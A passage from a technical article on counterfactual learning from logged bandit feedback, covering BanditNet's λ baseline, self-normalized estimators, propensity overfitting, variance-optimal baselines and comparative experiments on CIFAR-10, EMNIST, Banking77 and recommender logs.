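Suppose the lowest SNIPS risk any network can reach is 0.1. With λ = 0.05, the bracket is positive for every policy, so the learner minimizes the objective by avoiding all the logged actions, which shrinks S towards 0. With λ = 0.1, the best policy scores 0, but so does a policy that avoids all the logged actions. The theoretically correct λ is therefore at the boundary where propensity overfitting begins. With λ = 0.9, the best policy scores −0.8 when S = 1 and avoidance still scores 0, so the objective strongly favors the best policy.

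A large λ also rewards a high S for its own sake. A policy with a SNIPS risk of 0.12 and S = 1.05 scores −0.819 and beats the better policy, so the check on S in step 4 is important. With the 2018 grid, BanditNet therefore trains on a related objective that is safer to optimize and uses SNIPS to choose among the results, rather than strictly minimizing SNIPS.

### Baselines in reinforcement learning

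Subtracting a constant from the reward is an old technique in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and observing rewards. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, draws an action from the current policy and moves the parameters along ∇ log π(y | x), multiplied by the reward minus a baseline. The baseline reduces noise in the updates without changing their average, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to 0.

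The usual baseline, the policy's expected reward, can increase the gradient's variance even in REINFORCE. *ABC* (2026) gives an example with two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 1. If the policy chooses the better action with probability 0.9, the gradient's variance is 0.0009 without a baseline and 0.0576 with this baseline, 64 times as much.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that a constant also cancels on average when the actions come from a log, provided they are importance-weighted. But on any particular log, it adds −λ · ∇S to the gradient, which is zero only in expectation. REINFORCE draws new actions at every step, so these errors tend to average out. BanditNet reuses the same draws, so the errors accumulate and cause propensity overfitting. With logged data, λ therefore influences S as well as reducing noise.

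Recent research on language models has reached similar conclusions for methods that learn from another policy's outputs without importance weights, where the baseline changes the outcome even on average. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) prove for a simple tabular policy that training improves on the logging policy if the baseline is below the logging policy's expected reward. At or above that point, the learned policy can be worse and typically collapses onto a single action. For losses of 0 and 1, a reward baseline V corresponds to λ = 1 − V, so the condition for improvement is that λ is above the logging policy's risk. The values that worked for BanditNet meet this condition, since its logging policy had an error rate of about 49%.

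Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) attribute the benefit to pessimism, meaning caution about actions that the data don't cover, in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*. In their setting, which penalizes distance from a reference policy, lowering the reward baseline by a constant is equivalent to adding a term that trains the policy to imitate the logged actions. Raising λ in BanditNet has a similar effect, because the term −λ · S rewards the policy for putting probability on logged actions.

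But the best λ is not always close to 1. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on grade-school math problems and varied the baseline. Accuracy peaked when correct answers carried about 10–20% of the total weight. With a loss of 0 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones, this corresponds to a λ of 0.1 to 0.2 when half the recorded answers were correct, and 0.5 to 0.7 when a tenth were. These figures don't carry over directly to BanditNet, because their method caps the importance weights of wrong answers and gives correct ones a fixed weight. Their training also started from the model that had produced the answers, whereas BanditNet's network had to learn its task from the log.

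### Computing the constant instead of searching for it

Gupta and colleagues showed in 2024 that BanditNet belongs to a larger family. One member is IPS with an explicit baseline. Another is doubly robust estimation, which predicts the loss of every action with a model, averages the predictions under the new policy, and uses the importance-weighted records to correct the model's errors. If the model predicts the same loss c for everything, the average prediction is c for all policies and contributes nothing to the gradient, while the correction contains δ − c. All three methods then train on

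(1/n) Σᵢ (δᵢ − constant) · ∇π_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ

They differ only in the reasoning behind the constant, so what matters is its value. Gupta and colleagues derived the one that gives the gradient the least variance. The constant doesn't affect the expected gradient, so minimizing the variance means minimizing the expected squared length of a record's contribution, ‖∇π_θ(y | x)‖² · (δ − β)² / p². This is a quadratic function of β, and setting its derivative to zero gives (in losses, where they use rewards)

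β = E[ δ · ‖∇π_θ(y | x)‖² / p² ] / E[ ‖∇π_θ(y | x)‖² / p² ]

The resulting β is a weighted average of the losses, with the most weight on records that have large gradients and small propensities. It therefore stays within the range of the losses, and adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to β. This makes training equivariant to such shifts without any grid to adjust.

The best baseline β for training can be very different from the best one for evaluation. In the earlier example with two equally logged actions, the optimal β was −0.125 for estimating the risk, but it is 0.5 for estimating the gradient. The probabilities of the two actions sum to 1, so their gradients are equal and opposite, and with β = 0.5 every record contributes exactly the true gradient.

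The formula may also help explain BanditNet's large λ. With ten classes and a logging policy that is right 51% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, β is 0.99 if the gradient is equally large for every class, as it roughly would be in an untrained network. This is much higher than the logging policy's average loss of 0.49 because the wrong actions have small propensities and so dominate the average in the formula. The calculation is idealized and applies to the start of training, and β will change as the network learns.

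In 2018, Joachims and colleagues wrote that they couldn't use the variance-optimal baseline from REINFORCE because they couldn't sample new actions from the current policy. Gupta, de Rijke and colleagues reply that no new samples are necessary, since both expectations in the formula are over actions of the logging policy. A learner can estimate β from each batch and train once, which gave better policies than BanditNet in Gupta and colleagues' simulations. The 2018 paper also questioned whether gradient variance is the main difficulty when learning from a fixed log. The formula doesn't settle that question, because it minimizes the variance without limiting how far S can drift from 1.

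Estimating β from the same batch it corrects introduces a small bias, because the cancellation requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled action. In a deep network, finding the size of each record's gradient separately also takes a lot of computation. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) derives the same kind of baseline for language models from importance weights and gradient sizes. Its algorithm accumulates the necessary sums during a single backward pass, which training already uses to compute gradients.

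## Experiments: simulated feedback and records from working systems

### Turning labelled data into a log

A real log lacks the outcomes of actions not taken, so researchers usually test learning methods on a log simulated from a labelled dataset. For each example, a logging policy draws one label at random. The simulated log keeps the example, the drawn label, its propensity and its loss, such as 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, but not the true label. Alina Beygelzimer and John Langford used this supervised-to-bandit conversion in a 2009 paper, and it has since become standard.

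The test examples keep their labels, so researchers can calculate how well the learned policy performs. But the setting is artificial because the propensities are exact and ordinary classification has only one correct action for each example, which matters a great deal for BanditNet.

### Norm-POEM

Swaminathan and Joachims tested self-normalization in 2015 with Norm-POEM, which is POEM with SNIPS in place of IPS. They used four public datasets in which an example can have several labels. The loss was the Hamming loss, the number of labels the policy gets wrong per example. The logging policy was a classifier trained on a random 5% of the data. It drew labels four times for each training example. The Yeast log, for instance, had 6,000 records, and they set aside a quarter of these for validation.

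These are the average test losses over ten runs (lower is better):

| | Scene (6 labels) | Yeast (14 labels) | TMC (22 labels) | LYRL (4 labels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logging policy | 1.511 | 5.577 | 3.442 | 1.459 |
| POEM | 1.200 | 4.520 | 2.152 | 0.914 |
| POEM, losses shifted to be positive | 2.059 | 5.441 | 17.305 | 2.399 |
| Norm-POEM | 1.045 | 3.876 | 2.072 | 0.799 |
| Norm-POEM, losses shifted to be positive | 1.058 | 3.881 | 2.079 | 0.799 |
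| Norm-POEM without variance regularization | 1.072 | 3.905 | 3.609 | 0.806 |
| Same kind of model, trained on all labels | 0.657 | 2.830 | 1.187 | 0.222 |

Norm-POEM beat POEM on all four datasets, and the differences were statistically significant. Neither came close to the model with all the labels.

The shifted losses are the most direct test of propensity overfitting. On TMC, shifting the losses raised POEM's error from 2.152 to 17.305 wrong labels out of 22, while tossing a coin for each label would get 11 wrong. With positive losses, the average importance weight S of POEM's policy was 0.000, so the policy had learned to avoid the logged actions almost completely. With negative losses, S was 2.802, so the policy favored those actions. Norm-POEM's S was about 0.94 in both cases, and its loss barely changed.

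Even with self-normalization, the variance penalty mattered on TMC. Without the penalty, Norm-POEM's loss rose to 3.609, slightly worse than the logging policy's. The penalty made little difference on the other three datasets.

The results also varied a lot between runs, which the averages don't show. Norm-POEM beat POEM in nine of the ten Yeast runs that Swaminathan and Joachims listed in their reply to the conference's reviewers. They wrote that it won all ten, but in run 5 POEM did better, with a score of 4.206 against 4.359. In five of its nine wins, Norm-POEM was ahead by more than one label per example, and in the other four by about 0.3 or less. The five large gains came in the runs with the five best logging policies, so nearly all of the benefit on this dataset depended on how good the logging policy was.

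Norm-POEM also trained faster, even though each step takes more computation. Training on TMC took 228 seconds, compared with 717 for POEM with the same optimizer. Swaminathan and Joachims found that POEM kept increasing its weights to push the probability of every logged action toward 1, while Norm-POEM converged much earlier.

### BanditNet on CIFAR-10

The 2018 experiment moved from linear models to a deep network. Joachims and colleagues trained ResNet20, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They replaced the network's cross-entropy objective with BanditNet's and used a lower learning rate and a slower schedule, but otherwise kept the training procedure the same. The log came from a hand-coded policy that was wrong on about 49% of the training images.

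The test error fell from 13% to 8.2% as the log grew to about 250,000 records. At that size, BanditNet matched the same network trained on all 50,000 correct labels. This shows that the method can train a deep network from bandit feedback, but by then the log revealed most of the labels. Each image appears about five times, and a correct draw reveals its label. If the logging policy was right 51% of the time on every image, at least one of the five draws was correct for about 97% of the images.

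As λ varied, the SNIPS estimates on the training log roughly followed the test error, which supports using them to choose among the trained networks. But networks trained with λ from 0.8 to 1.0 did well, and at 1.0 wrong actions have no influence on training. On this dataset, then, a network could do well by imitating only the right actions, weighted by their inverse propensities.

The experiment used no variance regularization, so it can't show whether deep networks risk the kind of failure Norm-POEM had on TMC without that regularization.

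### The objection from action-stability

*Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) argues that BanditNet has a weakness that does not show up on classification data. The argument concerns overparameterized networks, which are large enough to fit every training record individually.

The best policy doesn't depend on which action the logging policy happened to draw in a context, so a good training objective should lead to that policy whichever action was drawn. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call an objective action-stable in a context if a single prediction is optimal no matter which action the log contains.

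Value-based learning trains a model f to predict the loss of each action by minimizing (f(x, y) − δ)² over the logged actions, then takes the action with the lowest predicted loss. Predicting the true loss of every action is optimal whichever action the logging policy drew.

In policy-based learning, there is usually no single policy that is optimal for every possible record. Each record contributes (δ − λ) · π(y | x) / p to BanditNet's objective. The best policy for that record gives the logged action a probability of 1 if δ is below λ and 0 if δ is above λ. Because probabilities sum to 1, one policy can be optimal for every possible record only if exactly one action has a loss below λ.

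With losses of 0 for the right label and 1 for all others, any λ between 0 and 1 meets this condition. With graded losses, there may be no such λ. Suppose three ads have losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 for one user, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for another. The first user requires a λ between 0.1 and 0.4, and the second a λ between 0.5 and 0.7. If λ is 0.6, the first two ads both have losses below λ for the first user, and a network that fits every record will show whichever one the log happens to contain. A separate λ for each context would solve this, but finding these values is generally as hard as predicting all the losses.

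The damage can be large. For two actions, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far such a network falls short of the best policy, even in the contexts it was trained on:

expected shortfall ≥ p · E_x [ u(x) · Δ(x) ]

Here p is the smallest propensity, u(x) is the probability that the objective is unstable in context x, and Δ(x) is the difference in expected loss between the two actions. If the logging policy chooses uniformly and the objective is always unstable, the shortfall is at least half the difference, which is no better than choosing at random. More randomization in the log, normally an advantage, makes the bound worse. For value-based learning, they prove that the shortfall is at most (2/√p) times the root-mean-square prediction error, so it approaches zero as that error does.

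The lower bound covers only the training contexts. For a policy that copies its answer from the most similar logged context, the researchers proved that the failure can persist on new contexts even with unlimited data. They conjectured the same for neural networks and supported this with a simulation. They generated 100 records with two actions and trained a network 20 times, redrawing the logged actions each time. The policies from plain IPS varied greatly with the draw, while those from value-based learning hardly changed.

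They also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a larger network, ResNet-18, and two constant reward baselines, 0.1 and −0.1, which correspond to λ = 0.9 and λ = 1.1. Setting λ to 0.9 makes the objective stable and is about the best value from the 2018 experiment. Setting it to 1.1 makes the objective unstable, because even wrong actions have losses below λ. They used two logs, one from a uniformly random policy and one from the 2018 logging policy. The unstable version did worst on both. Value-based learning did best overall, but the stable version did about as well on the log from the 2018 policy.

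The retest shows that the mechanism operates in a deep network, but BanditNet would probably not have selected λ = 1.1, since performance in the 2018 experiments had already declined above 1.0. Graded losses with a large network are the more serious case, because there may be no single safe λ. The theory covers that case, but the CIFAR-10 retest doesn't, and it used only one random seed. The unstable version visibly overfitted during training, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues acknowledge that stopping earlier might have helped. They add that policy-based learning may be the better choice if the model is too small to represent the true losses, if some actions have no chance of being logged, if unrecorded factors influenced the choices, or if actions are continuous.

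### Comparisons with newer policy-based methods

The objection is weaker for small models, which can't fit every record. Gupta and colleagues compared methods for training linear policies in a simulated recommender system with random rewards, so a good recommendation could fail and a poor one could succeed. Over 32 repetitions with batches of 1,024 records, BanditNet learned clearly better policies than IPS, and their variance-minimizing baseline learned better ones than BanditNet. The gradients were noisiest with IPS and least noisy with their baseline.

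They also trained on the whole log at every step, which makes it possible to optimize SNIPS directly. SNIPS then performed about as well as a baseline chosen to minimize the variance of the estimated value, but took longer to reach that level. This suggests that BanditNet's disadvantage in the other test came more from its constant λ than from using SNIPS as the objective.

BanditNet did much worse in Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*. Their own estimator limits the influence of very large weighted rewards. They compared seven methods on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, with three runs each. These are the accuracies with exact propensities:

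| | More accurate logging policy | Less accurate, more random logging policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging policy | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| BanditNet | 66.6% (± 6.4) | 85.5% (± 3.1) |
| Log-sum-exponential estimator | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Range of the other five methods | 88.3–89.2% | 86.9–88.6% |

BanditNet came last in both columns, and in the first it scored more than 20 points below the policy that produced its data. Its results also varied the most from run to run. When Behnamnia and colleagues flipped half of the rewards, BanditNet's accuracy fell to 57.0% and 63.4%, while the log-sum-exponential estimator stayed near 89%.

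These results are hard to reconcile with CIFAR-10, where BanditNet improved greatly on its logging policy. One possible explanation is a badly chosen λ, which can push BanditNet below the logging policy, as λ = 0 did in 2018. Another is the quality of the logging policy, since the first one on EMNIST left any method less than two points to gain and many to lose. In an earlier paper with overlapping authors, *Semi-supervised Batch Learning From Logged Data* (2022), BanditNet scored 84.6% (± 4.2) on a dataset of clothing images, while the best of four new methods reached 93.3%. Both papers were introducing competing methods. Their results show that BanditNet isn't a safe default, but they are weak evidence of how well it performs when carefully tuned.

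### Value-based learning with language models

*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) provides recent evidence for the value-based approach. Yuan adapted small language models to choose among listed answers, using only records of whether the chosen answer was right. The main test used Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages, with ten possible intents listed for each. The starting model chose the logged answers, with 10% of its probability spread evenly over all the options.

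Training minimized the squared difference between the probability of the chosen answer and a target of 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. After 5,000 records, the accuracy of the smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had risen from 85.1% to 93.1%. Training it on the correct labels for the same messages gave 94.6%. The 93.1% and 94.6% figures are averages over three seeds. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the gap between the two kinds of training was 0.6 points, but the full-label figure comes from one seed.

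Adding propensity weights brought no improvement. This is expected if the model can represent the true probabilities, because the best prediction for an action then does not depend on how often the logging policy chose it. The propensities affect only how a limited model distributes its errors.

Yuan also trained on only the correct answers, much as BanditNet does at λ = 1, but with a cross-entropy objective and no weights. On Banking77 this reached 90.5%, compared with 93.1% for learning from both correct and wrong answers. On a dataset of emotional messages, where the logging policy was wrong more than half the time, it reached 61.5%, compared with 82.7%. The runs that used only correct answers had just one seed on each dataset. The finding that λ = 1 works well on CIFAR-10 may therefore not carry over to harder tasks, where failures make up most of the log.

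Value-based learning can also overfit. When Yuan flipped 30% of the outcomes and trained to the end, accuracy on Banking77 dropped to 73.4%, lower than the starting model's. Stopping training early, based on how well the model predicted held-out outcomes, prevented this drop.

Yuan's comparison with full labels shows that value-based learning can work well. It doesn't show that value-based learning beats POEM or BanditNet, because Yuan didn't test them. The feedback was again simulated from labels, and each message had only one right answer.

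### Records from working systems

With real records, an estimator that evaluates a fixed policy well may still be a poor training objective, because a learner can exploit errors in the estimates when choosing a new policy.

Gupta and colleagues tested evaluation on records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion shop. They came from a campaign for men's clothing in which the shop chose its recommendations uniformly at random. The table gives the error of each estimate relative to the policy's true value:

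| Estimator | Mean relative error | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPS | 0.1277 | 0.0142 |
| Doubly robust | 0.1144 | 0.0366 |
| SNIPS | 0.1113 | 0.0372 |
| Optimal baseline | 0.1078 | 0.0383 |

The order agrees with the theory, but SNIPS and the optimal baseline differ by 0.0035, less than a tenth of either standard deviation, so there is little reason to prefer one over the other based on these data. Uniform logging is also an easy case, because no product has a tiny propensity.

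The Criteo advertising log is much harder. Its smallest propensities are so low that, even with 200 million records, BanditNet's Theorem 2 gives no guarantee about the range of S to search. Lefortier and colleagues released the log two years before BanditNet appeared, intending it as a test-bed for both learning and evaluation.

In their 2015 reply to reviewers, Swaminathan and Joachims mentioned an early experiment with the search engine of arXiv, the archive of research papers, besides their work with Bloomberg. They said preliminary results suggested that clicks could help train a good ranking system, but gave no figures.
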